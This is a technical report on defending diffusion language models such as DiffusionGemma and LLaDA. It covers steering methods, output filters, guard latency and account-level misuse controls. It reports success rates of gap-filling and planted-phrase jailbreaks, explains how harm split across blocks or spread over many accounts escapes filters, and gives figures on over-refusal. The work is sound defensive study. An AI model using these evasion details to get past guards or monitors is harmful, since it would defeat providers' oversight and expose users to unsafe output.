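Yusuf and colleagues describe the method as steering text towards "provably safe regions". *The Tokens Strike Back*, which has two of the same authors, states that the method as implemented has no such guarantee. Calculating the true β would require comparing the text with nearly all the training data at every step.

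Matching by position may also miss an unsafe phrase that starts one word later in the draft than in the example. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that the averages can't represent how words depend on one another, so the method has trouble detecting a harmful combination of ordinary words.

Steering had modest effects. When LLaDA's base model continued toxic passages from the web, the share of unsafe continuations fell from 19.8 to 14.8 per cent. On the chat version, the planted-phrase attack's success rate fell from 46 to 30 per cent, but the gap-filling attack's fell only from 60 to 57 per cent. These are the best results from several settings.

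More surprisingly, the method cut LLaDA's refusal rate on ordinary jailbreak prompts from 87 to 7 per cent, while harmful answers stayed at about 4 per cent. Roughly nine in ten answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. A developer would have to read them to tell whether they were helpful, evasive or broken.

### One denoising step by hand

Suppose the draft reads "My neighbour is a ___" and the vocabulary has four tokens. The numbers are invented percentages. The last column shows DiffuGuard's repair if the insult had been in the finished block.

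| Token | Model | Unsafe examples | Corrected, β = 0.5 | Corrected, β = 1 | Corrected, β = 4 | DiffuGuard repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [INSULT] | 40 | 70 | 25 | 14 | 0.2 | 0 |
| friend | 30 | 10 | 43 | 55 | 88 | 50 |
| stranger | 20 | 10 | 23 | 25 | 12 | 33 |
| teacher | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.4 | 17 |

For β = 1, the insult's new weight is 0.4² ÷ 0.7, or about 0.23, and the weight of "friend" is 0.3² ÷ 0.1, or 0.9. The four weights add up to about 1.63, and dividing by that total gives the insult a probability of 14 per cent and "friend" 55 per cent. A sampler that takes the most probable token would write the insult without steering, but with β at 0.5 or more it writes "friend".

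The harmless word "teacher" also becomes less likely, because the rule favours words that were already more likely. At β = 4, one word gets almost all the probability, which could make the text repetitive over a whole block. The rule would make the same correction if the sentence came from a news report quoting the insult.

DiffuGuard's ban removes only one exact token and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so a second insult in the vocabulary would have become more likely.

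The correction can also make a harmful word more likely if the model already gives it a very high probability. Suppose the model gives an insult 90 per cent and the other words 5, 3 and 2 per cent, while the unsafe examples give the insult 70 per cent. The rule then treats the insult as more typical of safe text than of unsafe text, and with β = 1 it raises the probability to 97 per cent. Corrections therefore work best early, before the probabilities concentrate on particular words.

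### SADDER: correcting only the risky positions

The Safety-Aware Denoiser changes every open position, including those where nothing is wrong. SADDER, which *The Tokens Strike Back* introduced in October 2026, first decides which positions need correction. The developer runs pairs of harmful and safe answers through the model and records the average internal state for each kind. During generation, a position counts as risky if its state is closer to the harmful average:

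score = (state at the position − midpoint of the two averages) · direction from safe to harmful

If the score is above zero, SADDER applies the same update rule as before. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. In the neighbour example, a score below zero would leave the insult at 40 per cent, which would be correct if the insult were part of a quotation but not if it were abuse.

The gate largely preserved the quality of harmless text on LLaDA's base model. Perplexity on harmless prompts rose from 17.5 to 18.4 with SADDER, compared with 30.0 with the full correction. On toxic web passages, 38.6 per cent of continuations were unsafe with no defence, 32.4 per cent with the full correction and 29.4 per cent with SADDER. However, the full correction was safer than SADDER on a second set of prompts, and on Dream it was safer on both sets.

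*The Tokens Strike Back* also tested SADDER and the full correction on uniform diffusion, which DiffusionGemma uses. In a masked model, the correction has to reach a position before the sampler fills it, whereas in a uniform model any token can still change. The researchers therefore checked every position at every step. On a research model called UDLM, SADDER reduced unsafe continuations from 68.5 to 45.9 per cent, slightly better than the full correction's best result of 47.4. On another, Duo, the full correction was safer at every strength tested, but SADDER kept harmless text closer to the reference texts. Both models only continued passages, so these tests don't show whether SADDER would help a uniform chat model refuse requests.

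SADDER gave little protection against jailbreaks. On Dream, it lowered the gap-filling attack's success rate from 82 to 78 per cent by the HarmBench classifier's scoring, and brought no improvement by Llama Guard's scoring. A version that starts with the full correction and then switches to the gate lowered the planted-phrase attack's success rate from 52 to 43 per cent.

### Adaptive steering and remasking

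Lee and colleagues' method changes the model's internal states and can also erase most of the prompt. Before deployment, the developer uses example texts to find two directions among those states. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other points from harmful answers towards refusals.

1. At each step, the program averages the states of the tokens kept so far and measures how far the average lies in the harmful direction. At the first step it uses the blanks, since nothing else exists yet.
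2. It converts this measurement s into a strength g = (s − τ) ÷ δ, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The threshold τ is 7 for LLaDA. If δ were 2, a measurement of 6 would give no steering, 8 would give half strength and 9 or more would give full strength.
3. It shifts the states at the remaining blanks towards refusal, in proportion to g.
4. After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier estimates whether the answer is unsafe.
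5. If so, the program blanks the whole block and 80 per cent of the prompt. The model fills both in again, with the steering still active.

The average success rate of three attacks against LLaDA fell from 41 to 23 per cent on requests from JailbreakBench, while computation rose by 19.5 per cent. For Dream, the rate fell only from 18.5 to 17.3 per cent, and a safety reminder in the prompt worked better.

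The fifth stage provided most of the protection against the gap-filling attack. On LLaDA, the attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time against the full method. Without the classifier that triggers the remasking, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time, almost the same as with no defence. On Dream, blanking the entire prompt instead of 60 per cent of it cut the attack's success rate from 78 to 27 per cent.

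Hiding a request from the model makes it hard to answer, whether the request is harmful or is a harmless one that the classifier flagged by mistake. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose only from 13 to 17 per cent when the researchers blanked the whole prompt. But the refusal rate doesn't count fluent answers to the wrong question, so a developer should also measure how many flagged harmless requests still get a relevant answer.

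### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods on the gap-filling attack. The success rates are for LLaDA, except for SADDER, where they are for Dream.

| Method | Signal of danger | What it changes | Extra computation | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuGuard | Difference between the states for the bare request and the full prompt | Which tokens the sampler keeps; most of a flagged first block | 8 to 49% more forward passes on Dream | 99% to 52%; 97% to 94% in a re-test |
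| Safety-Aware Denoiser | Resemblance to unsafe examples | Token probabilities at all open positions | No extra forward passes; comparison with the examples | 60% to 57% |
| SADDER | The same, plus internal states at each position | Token probabilities at risky positions | No extra forward passes | 82% to 78% |
| Adaptive steering and remasking | Average internal state | States at the blanks; a flagged first block and most of the prompt | 19.5% | 86% to 63% |

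The figures for extra computation on Dream come from *The Tokens Strike Back*, which counted forward passes under two attacks. Li and colleagues, who developed DiffuGuard, called its delay negligible.

Other defences stopped this kind of attack much more often. The attack succeeded against LLaDA about 1 per cent of the time after A2D training and 9 per cent with ReFuse. The tests differ, but the gap is large enough that a developer should try training and prompt filtering first, and add steering only if it stops attacks that the other two miss.

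### How far a program can trust the drafts

Steering depends on reading an unfinished text correctly. In tests on DiffusionGemma, early drafts usually showed the topic and length of the answer, which may be enough for a rough safety check, but they were less reliable for details. A sign of refusal in a draft is also little evidence that the answer will be safe. *Beyond Token Positions* found such signs even in unsafe runs, and in LLaDA it counted refusal words with a combined probability of only 0.6 per cent. A program would therefore have to check how strong these signs are and how long they last.

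The model's confidence is also an inconsistent sign of whether its answers are correct. Asaria and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma assigned higher confidence to the tokens in correct answers than to those in wrong ones. Confidence separated the two fairly well on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.75, but on factual questions the AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing. A program therefore can't treat a dangerous claim as harmless just because the model's confidence in it is low.

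Accepted tokens sometimes change, but the median generation dropped only two. The average was much higher, so a minority of answers accounted for most of the changes. Asaria and colleagues also found that the sampler accepts the empty positions at the end of the block first. A check that counts accepted tokens could therefore treat a draft as well advanced when it contains almost no words.

A token's position may matter as well. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) compared ways of choosing which tokens to keep on mathematics problems. Keeping confident tokens anywhere in the text, before the text to their left existed, lowered accuracy by 3 to 46 percentage points compared with working from left to right. Keeping several tokens per step instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points. This suggests that a safety check should give less weight to isolated words far ahead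 of the finished text, although nobody has tested that on harmful requests.

A later check has more text to judge but less chance to change it. Lee and colleagues found that signs of harm in LLaDA were weak early on and strong near the end. Yet on Dream, the gap-filling attack succeeded 59 per cent of the time with a check a quarter of the way through and 76 per cent with a check at the end. Checking LLaDA after every block instead of once lowered the attack's success rate from 59 to 53 per cent but raised the extra computation from about 20 to 39 per cent.

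### Fewer steps leave fewer chances

These methods have been tested mainly at slow generation speeds. Li and colleagues used 64 steps to generate 128 tokens, or two tokens per step, and Lee and colleagues used one token per step. DiffusionGemma finishes about 20 tokens per forward pass, and there are no published results for any of the four methods on it.

In the jailbreak tests, the Safety-Aware Denoiser made corrections during about 18 of 64 steps. The same share of a typical 12-step DiffusionGemma block is three or four steps. Short factual answers allow even fewer corrections, since the sampler accepted tokens only 3.3 times on average before it finished. On longer answers, it accepted 13 to 26 tokens at once, so a complete harmful sentence can appear between one check and the next.

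Each correction would have to be stronger to have the same total effect, which makes damage to the text more likely. Corrections would also have to come before the model's predictions are nearly certain. DiffusionGemma accepts tokens at an average entropy of 0.002 to 0.012, which corresponds to a probability of around 99.9 per cent for the leading candidate, and a mild adjustment would barely affect such a prediction.

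Repairs also add proportionally more time on a fast model. DiffuGuard's eight extra steps add 12.5 per cent to a 64-step answer but 67 per cent to a 12-step block. At DiffusionGemma's speed on an H100, they would take about 0.11 seconds. Checking the draft has to be fast too, since a step lasts less than 14 milliseconds. All four methods use internal states or simple comparisons, because a separate guard model would usually take longer than the step.

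If the program stops correcting DiffusionGemma's predictions after the first few steps, the model can put the harmful word back later. The vectors that the model passes between steps could also carry the original prediction forward, so a developer would need to calculate them from the corrected probabilities.

Slowing down only when a draft looks suspicious would restore some chances to intervene. Suppose a check flags 2 per cent of blocks, and the sampler gives each of them 36 steps on top of the usual 12. The average rises by 6 per cent, to 12.72 steps per block. Most users would notice no delay, and the program would have four times as many steps in which to correct a flagged block. Tests would be needed to show whether the extra steps make the answers safer.

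### Garbled text and needless refusals

Over-correction can make a defence look better than it is, because a judge may count broken text as safe or a tester may leave it out. When Hazimeh and colleagues re-tested Dream with DiffuGuard, it gave harmful answers to 1.03 per cent of direct requests. The set had at most 180 requests, so that rate must be one harmful answer out of 97. The other 83 or so answers were probably invalid or impossible to judge, since the researchers excluded such answers from their rates.

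In the same test, refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 28 to 49 per cent. On LLaDA they rose only from 12 to 13 per cent, so a setting that suits one model can be far too aggressive for another.

Fluency tests should cover harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. *The Tokens Strike Back* adapted a related method that steers internal states and tested it on LLaDA's base model. The method cut unsafe continuations from 39 to 22 per cent. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.6 on harmless prompts but from 21 to 225 on harmful ones, so part of the safety gain may have come from text that made little sense.

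A fall in refusals can also be misleading. Dream refused 56 per cent of harmless XSTest requests with no defence and 18 per cent with the version of SADDER that starts with the full correction, but the share of harmful answers to the matching harmful requests rose from zero to 6.9 per cent. The method made Dream less likely to refuse in general, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

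## Checking finished text without losing the speed

An output filter checks the model's finished text and blocks harmful content before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless, and unlike the steering methods, it doesn't have to interpret half-finished drafts. But the check takes time. An extra 50 milliseconds hardly matters when a system needs most of a second to write 200 words, but DiffusionGemma writes them in less than a fifth of a second, so the same check makes the user wait over 25% longer.

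### When an output filter can run

*SentGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for autoregressive models, describes the timing of checks as a schedule of calls to a guard model. At one extreme, the guard runs once, after the last token. It then has the full context, but the service has to either hold back the whole answer until the check or show unchecked text. At the other extreme, the guard runs after every token. It can stop an answer quickly, but a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 calls, many of them on unfinished sentences. SentGuard runs after each sentence.

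The natural way to check a diffusion model's output is block by block, so a 1,000-token answer from DiffusionGemma takes only four checks. Blocks have a fixed length, so one can end mid-sentence. A service can hold back the unfinished sentence until the next block completes it.

### How a streaming guard works

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guard models from the developers of Qwen. One version reads complete texts, and another checks an answer as it is generated. The streaming version is a language model with two small classifiers attached to its final layer, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After each new token, the answer classifier labels the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. The guard caches its calculations for earlier tokens, so it processes each token only once. To avoid false alarms from a single odd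 word, it flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial.

Training such a guard requires knowing where an answer turns harmful, but most datasets label only whole answers. Zhao and colleagues cut each harmful answer off after every token and had several models continue it. They marked the harmful turn at the first token where at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge rated the text up to that point unsafe.

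Checking only part of the answer is somewhat less accurate. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version averaged an F1 score of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete texts. In a test of 813 answers, the first token it flagged was about 86 per cent of the time in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. It did worse when the model wrote out its reasoning first, catching about 67 per cent of cases within 128 tokens.

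*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that reads the chat model's internal states instead of running a second language model. The add-on has about 16 million parameters and checks each token before the user sees it. It scored higher than the streaming Qwen3Guard on four of five test sets and lower on the fifth (73.9 against 78.3). With Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia A800 chip, it added 2.33 milliseconds per token, or 12 per cent of the total time for a 1,024-token answer. If it checked DiffusionGemma's output one token at a time at the same speed, it would add about 600 milliseconds to a block that takes 173 milliseconds to write.

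### Why an unfinished block breaks a streaming guard

Streaming guards are designed for text that only grows at the end, but any word in an unfinished diffusion block can still change. If the tenth token changes, the guard's cached calculations for every later token are out of date, and it has to read the block again. Reading a 256-token block at each of 12 denoising steps means processing 3,072 tokens. DiffusionGemma's early drafts also contain random tokens, which were not in the guard's training data. The rule about two unsafe tokens in a row doesn't help either, since neighbouring tokens in a draft may both disappear at the next step.

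The assumption holds again once the sampler freezes a block, because finished blocks reach the guard as ordinary text, 256 tokens at a time. The guard can process each new block in one pass and keep its cache for the next.

The cache matters more as answers get longer. Without it, the guard has to reread the whole answer at every check. For n blocks of 256 tokens, it reads

256 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 128 × n × (n + 1) tokens

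If the guard rechecks the whole answer after each 256-token block, it processes 2,560 tokens for a 1,024-token answer, or 2.5 times the text. For 16 blocks, about the average length in thinking mode, it processes 8.5 times the text. Zhao and colleagues found the same growth when they resubmitted an answer to their full-text guard every 32 tokens.

With DiffusionGemma, a probe could use less compute by scoring the internal states from the pass that adds each finished block to the model's cache. Those states come from ordinary left-to-right attention over final text, so the probe would avoid both random tokens and words that are still changing. The last block would need an extra pass, because the model normally stops without caching it. Nobody has published a test of this approach.

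### The time budget for one block

At 1,479 tokens per second, a block takes 256 ÷ 1,479 seconds, or about 173 milliseconds. That covers about 13 forward passes of roughly 13 milliseconds each. Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction writes 303 tokens per second and takes about 845 milliseconds for the same amount of text. If the model waits for each check, then

added time = time per check ÷ time to write the block

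A 50-millisecond check therefore adds 29 per cent for DiffusionGemma and 6 per cent for Gemma 4.

Measured times for real guards are close to that. *RealGuard* (2026) reports averages of 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds for guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for guards of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090 gaming card, but only 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the chat model's forward pass. Guards that write out their reasoning before deciding are much slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 664 milliseconds with reasoning and 67 without on one H100.

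| Check | Time, ms | Added to a DiffusionGemma block | Added to the same text from Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe sharing the model's forward pass | 4 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Guard with 1 billion parameters | 29 | 17% | 3% |
| Guard with 3 billion parameters | 50 | 29% | 6% |
| Guard with 8 billion parameters | 68 | 39% | 8% |
| Guard that reasons in writing | 664 | 384% | 79% |

These times come from different chips and test sets, and a guard will take longer to check a long answer. Even so, if the 8-billion-parameter guard added a 68-millisecond wait after every block, DiffusionGemma would still produce about 1,060 tokens per second and Gemma 4 about 280, so DiffusionGemma's lead would shrink from 4.9 times to 3.8.

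A filter that is fast on average can still cause occasional long delays. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small prompt filter with a median time of 41 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred took 326 milliseconds or more. If a block filter were slow equally often and the delays were independent, about 15 per cent of 16-block answers would have at least one such delay. A provider should therefore ask for the 99th percentile as well as the average.

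A filter can return its verdict before its explanation. *RealGuard* takes a further 218 to 245 milliseconds to write a reason for its verdict, longer than DiffusionGemma takes to write a block. *Protect* (2025) returns its verdict on text after a median of 65 milliseconds and sends the explanation later, for the service's records.

None of these delays matters much to a person reading a chat, because a block is about 200 words and takes 50 seconds to read. They matter when another program is waiting for the text, or when the model writes thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before the answer.

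### Ways to keep the speed

The best general remedy is to hold back each block and check it while the model writes the next one. SentGuard does this with sentences. On DiffusionGemma, the first block would be ready after 173 milliseconds and its check would end at 241, while the model was still writing the second. In a four-block answer, only the last check adds to the total time, so a 68-millisecond guard adds 10 per cent, instead of the 39 per cent it would add if the model waited for every check. If the guard flags a block, the service throws away whatever the model has written since. This assumes that there is spare computing power for the guard. On a home graphics card, it would compete with the model for memory and processing time.

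The arrangement stops saving time if checking a block takes longer than generating one. With a 664-millisecond guard, the checks would queue up and the four-block answer would take 2.8 seconds in total. Checking the complete answer once would reduce the total to about 1.4 seconds. Running the block checks in parallel on several chips would also take 1.4 seconds, and the user would see the first block sooner.

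A service can avoid the delay by showing each block as soon as it is generated and checking it in parallel. If the guard flags a block, the service removes the text from the screen. Few people could read much in 68 milliseconds, but a program that receives the text can save it immediately. With the 664-millisecond guard, DiffusionGemma would generate nearly 1,000 more tokens before the check finished, compared with about 200 for Gemma 4. This method suits only mild harms, such as rude language.

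A two-stage check, like the one for prompts, also saves time. If a 4-millisecond probe sends 10 per cent of blocks to a 68-millisecond guard, the average check takes 10.8 milliseconds and adds 6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues built a system with these proportions, in which the first classifier was about a third the size of the second but used 77 per cent of the total computation because it read all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe was therefore an effective way to reduce computation further.

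Kramár and colleagues send a case to a language model only when the probe is unsure, meaning its score falls in a band around its threshold. The probe decides the clear cases alone, including clear refusals. Widening the band improved accuracy up to a point, after which sending more cases to the language model increased the errors. Harmful text that the probe confidently clears never reaches the language model, which is the better guard.

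Finally, a provider can check only answers on dangerous topics, such as weapons or cyberattacks. If 5 per cent of requests get the full check, the average delay falls to 3.4 milliseconds per block. Answers on other topics go out unchecked, as do answers to dangerous requests whose topic the service fails to recognise.

The table applies these methods to a 1,024-token answer from DiffusionGemma, with the 68-millisecond guard and the proportions above. Times are averages in milliseconds.

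| Method | First text shown | Answer complete | What can reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 173 | 692 | Everything |
| One check of the whole answer | 760 | 760 | Harm that the guard misses |
| Wait for a check after every block | 241 | 964 | The same, plus early blocks of an answer that turns harmful later |
| Hold back each block while writing the next | 241 | 760 | The same as waiting after every block |
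| Show each block at once and check in parallel | 173 | 692 | Every block, until its check ends |
| Probe first, guard for 10% of blocks | 184 | 736 | Harm that the probe clears, as well as the guard's misses |
| Check risky topics only | 177 | 706 | Everything on other topics or in disguise |

A provider can combine these methods by holding back each block and using the probe first. This would add about 11 milliseconds to the answer on average and is probably the best default for a chat service.

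For dangerous topics, checking the whole answer is better, and a fast model shortens the wait. DiffusionGemma writes 1,024 tokens in 0.69 seconds, so the user would get the checked answer after about 1.4 seconds even with the slow reasoning guard. Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction takes 3.4 seconds to write an answer of that length, before any checking.

Checking the whole answer also gives the guard fewer chances to make a mistake. If each check wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000 and the errors are independent, a harmless 16-block answer has a 1.6 per cent chance of being refused when the guard checks every block. Real errors probably cluster in the same answers, so the true figure would be lower. Providers should still measure the benign refusal rate per answer, not per check.

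The service also has to decide what to do when a check flags text. Zhao and colleagues connected their streaming guard to CARE, a system that holds back the latest 40 tokens and has the model rewrite them, up to five times, if the guard flags them. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the share of safe answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent by one judge's scoring and from 64.7 to 95.7 per cent by another's. The rewriting added an average wait of 70 tokens. If DiffusionGemma rewrote a whole block each time, five attempts would take about 0.9 seconds, plus the time for the checks.

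### LLaDA-Guard: a guard built from a diffusion model

Most guard models read a text and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard, a version of LLaDA that *Safety Reconstructed* introduced in September 2026, instead tests which of the two labels better explains the text.

1. The guard gets the prompt, the answer and the label "unsafe", with 15 per cent of the answer's tokens blanked out at random.
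2. It calculates how probable the original tokens are in those blanks.
3. It does the same with the label "safe".
4. It repeats the procedure with three random sets of blanks for each label and averages the results.

The score is the difference between the two averages:

s = log p(answer | prompt, unsafe) − log p(answer | prompt, safe)

The guard estimates each log-probability for the whole answer by scaling up the result for the blanks. The score, s, is the log-probability under "unsafe" minus the one under "safe". If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the probability that the answer is unsafe is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). For example, in a 100-token answer with 15 blanks, the log-probabilities of the hidden words might add up to −30.0 under "unsafe" and −30.6 under "safe". Scaling by 100 ÷ 15 gives −200 and −204, so the score is 4 and the answer has a 98 per cent chance of being unsafe. To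 check a prompt, the guard blanks part of the prompt instead and sees only the label and the remaining words.

The idea is that a guard can't rely on one alarming phrase if it has to account for all the words. *Safety Reconstructed* compares LLaDA-Guard with other guards on six test sets, three of prompts and three of answers. The table gives each guard's average F1 scores on prompts and on answers, the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking prompts it accepts, and its calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

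| Guard | F1, prompts | F1, answers | Harmless prompts accepted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 80.5 | 89.3 | 87.9 | 8.8 |
| WildGuard | 79.2 | 90.4 | 77.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, full-text version | 76.0 | 89.5 | 80.2 | 13.8 |
| NemoGuard | 80.3 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 94.8 | 9.5 |

LLaDA-Guard's narrow lead in F1 over all six sets comes from its scores on prompts. On answers, which are what an output filter checks, WildGuard is slightly better and Qwen3Guard is about equal. LLaDA-Guard's real advantages are that it accepts more harmless prompts than the other strong guards and has more reliable confidence figures, which a two-stage filter needs to decide which cases to pass on.

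LLaDA-Guard also judges the answer more independently of the prompt than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard do. In 250 pairs, the researchers attached the same safe answer to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of answers flagged as unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. NemoGuard, which has a separate template for checking answers, rose by only 0.4 points. A filter strongly influenced by the prompt could block a good refusal.

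The main drawback is the extra computation. Three sets of blanks for each of two labels require six forward passes, while an ordinary guard typically needs one. The passes can run in parallel, but that doesn't reduce the total computation, and *Safety Reconstructed* doesn't report times in milliseconds. Using one set of blanks per label would require only two passes, and in the researchers' tests this mainly made the confidence figures less reliable.

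Checking block by block would take even more computation. LLaDA-Guard uses attention in both directions, so each new block changes its calculations for all the earlier ones, and it can't simply reuse a cache. For a four-block answer, it would process about 15,400 answer tokens, compared with 1,024 for a streaming guard. It is therefore better suited to a single check of the complete answer, or to the second stage of a two-stage filter. It also has no special ability to read DiffusionGemma's drafts, which contain random tokens instead of blanks.

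### Harm spread over several blocks

A harmful answer can consist of blocks that each look harmless. A guard that reads each block separately will miss it, so every check should cover the prompt and all the finished blocks. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much context helps in defending Anthropic's models against attacks. Testers sent 695,000 queries to a system that judged prompts and answers separately, and found 13 serious ways around it. They found 2 in 226,000 queries to a classifier that read each answer together with its prompt, about half the rate per query, but the new classifier increased computation by about 50 per cent.

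A filter with full context can still act too late. If an answer becomes dangerous only in its third block, the user has already seen the first two. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) proposes a guard that estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, instead of waiting for a violation. That could be useful for a diffusion model, whose next 256 tokens arrive together, but the guard would sometimes stop answers that would have stayed harmless. Where partial information is dangerous, the service should hold back the whole answer.

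Releasing text in blocks has one advantage over releasing single tokens. When harm begins early in a block, the guard can check up to 255 later tokens before the block is released. If detecting the harm takes 100 tokens, a streaming guard has already let those tokens through, while a block filter can still stop them. This advantage disappears when harm begins in the last few tokens of a block.

### Tool calls that run before the check ends

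A service can remove text from a screen, but it can't take back an email an agent has sent or restore a file the agent has deleted without a backup. The check on a tool call therefore has to finish before the call runs. Holding back one block while the model writes the next doesn't save time here, because the agent needs the result of the call before it can continue.

A 68-millisecond check takes longer than the roughly 41 milliseconds DiffusionGemma needs to write a short command in a rigid format. With the check included, DiffusionGemma's speed advantage over Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction on such a turn falls from about 8 times to less than 4. An agent that makes 50 calls would spend 3.4 seconds waiting for checks, which is still little if each tool takes a second to respond.

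A provider can reduce the wait by using a probe first, or by letting low-risk tool calls run during the check. A call is low-risk only if it changes nothing and sends nothing outside the system. Even a web search can reveal private data in its query.

The software that runs the tools should also take commands only from finished blocks. A draft can contain a complete, valid command several steps before the model replaces it with a different one. A program that acts as soon as it finds a valid command could delete the wrong file, even if the guard would have approved the final version.

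## Controls for hosted and downloadable models

Filters and checks work only if the program that runs the model includes them. On a hosted service, the provider controls that program and can also limit how much each customer generates, keep records and close accounts. After a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them decides which of these controls to keep.

### Limits on tokens as well as requests

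A limit on requests controls the number of answers but not their length. Inception, which hosts the Mercury diffusion models, limits both. In September 2026, its free tier allowed 1,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute, and its pay-as-you-go tier allowed three times as much. The number of answers an account can get is the lower of two figures:

answers per minute = min(request limit, output-token limit ÷ tokens per answer)

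| Answers per minute | Free tier | Pay-as-you-go tier |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens each, request limit only | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 500 tokens each, both limits | 200 | 600 |
| 50 tokens each, both limits | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The token cap reduces the number of 500-token answers by 80 per cent but has no effect on answers shorter than 100 tokens. It also removes most of the advantage of a fast model. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* gives a speed of 1,068 tokens per second for Mercury 3, released in October 2026. At that speed, two parallel requests are enough to reach the free tier's cap. A model that writes 200 tokens per second would need nine, but the account would get the same amount of text from either model.

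These caps are too high to prevent misuse by themselves. If one attempt in 1,000 gets a harmful answer, an account making 200 attempts a minute has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in the first minute and an 86 per cent chance within ten minutes. The dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated sent about 117 messages a minute, which would fit easily within the free tier's request limit. OpenAI says its rate limits help it manage server load and keep the service available to as many people as possible. Limits of this size are better suited to that purpose than to preventing misuse.

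Daily limits restrict sustained use more effectively than per-minute limits. OpenAI sets both daily and per-minute limits on requests and tokens, and raises them automatically as customers move up its usage tiers. Inception's published limits are all per minute. Its free accounts also have a one-time credit of 100 million tokens, enough for at most 200,000 answers of 500 tokens. A paying customer at the output limit could generate 864,000 such answers a day for about $300 at Mercury 3's list price, plus the cost of the prompts. A daily cap of one million output tokens would limit a new account to 2,000.

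### Monitoring accounts as well as answers

A filter that checks one answer at a time can miss disguised requests and misuse spread across many short, ordinary-looking messages. A provider can catch some of these cases by adding up the filter's flags for each account.

A filter that misses most disguised requests can still identify the account sending them. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.74 per cent of harmless requests, as ReFuse did on LLaDA. A harmless customer who sends 200 requests in a day would get about 1.5 flags on average, with about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting eight or more. If the filter catches only one in ten disguised requests, an attacker who sends 200 of them would get about 20 flags on average, with a more than 99.9 per cent chance of getting at least eight.

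The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a historian or security researcher might trigger the same false alarm all day. Even if errors are independent, about 14 of every 100,000 harmless accounts would reach eight flags each day. When an account reaches the threshold, the provider should therefore treat that as a reason to pause and review the account, not as proof of misuse.

An attacker can also spread the requests over many accounts. In the Moonshot case, each account sent about six requests a day, so a filter that catches one in ten would average only 0.6 flags per account a day. The provider would have to link the accounts through payment details, network addresses or repeated wording, and add up the flags for the whole group.

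Human review alone may be too slow to prevent harm. At Inception's free-tier limit, an account could get 2,000 answers of 500 tokens in the ten minutes a reviewer might take to respond. An automatic suspension would stop nearly all of them. For less serious alerts, the provider could cut the account's limit to 5,000 tokens a minute until someone reviews it. The account could then get at most 100 more answers in ten minutes, and a wrongly flagged customer could keep using the service.

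Reviewers need logs of prompts, finished answers, filter scores, sampler settings and the model version. Inception says its chat service doesn't accept a random seed and can't exactly reproduce an earlier answer, so an investigator can't regenerate a missing one. These logs take little space. At four characters per token, an account that used the free tier's full output limit all day would produce about 576 megabytes of text. Keeping every draft would take roughly 12 times as much space for a model like DiffusionGemma, so a provider could keep drafts only for flagged blocks.

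Some customers need the provider to keep no text, and Inception arranges this case by case. Even then, the provider could count how often an account is flagged, if the agreement allows it.

### Restricting gap-filling, sampler settings and drafts

Gap-filling needs tighter controls than chat because the user supplies text on both sides of the answer. Inception offers it through two code-editing services. One takes the code before and after a gap and returns code to fill it. The other takes a file with a marked region and returns a new version of that region. A filter for either service should check the surrounding and new text together, since each may look harmless alone.

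A provider can also limit the size of the gap. For its second service, Inception recommends regions of 10 to 15 lines (about 100 to 150 tokens), with a practical maximum of about 25 lines. Inception recommends these sizes to keep responses fast, but a provider could enforce a similar maximum for safety. The service returns each edit only when it is complete, so a filter can check the whole edit at once.

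Limiting sampler settings makes refusal tests more useful, because the provider can test the full range available to customers. These settings can affect the results, as with LLaDA, whose failure rate depended heavily on answer length and the remasking rule. Inception limits the temperature for chat to between 0.5 and 1.0. If a customer requests a value outside that range, it uses the model's default and returns a warning. Its code-editing service allows temperatures from 0 to 2. Inception doesn't present these limits as safety measures, but they reduce the range of settings an assessor has to test. Answer length needs its own tests, because customers can set the maximum length.

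Inception's chat service also has an optional mode, called "diffusing", that sends customers the model's full draft at each stage of refinement. If a filter checks only finished blocks, customers might see a harmful draft that the model later changes. A provider that relies on output filtering should turn this mode off or check every draft before sending it.

### What Inception and Google publish about safeguards

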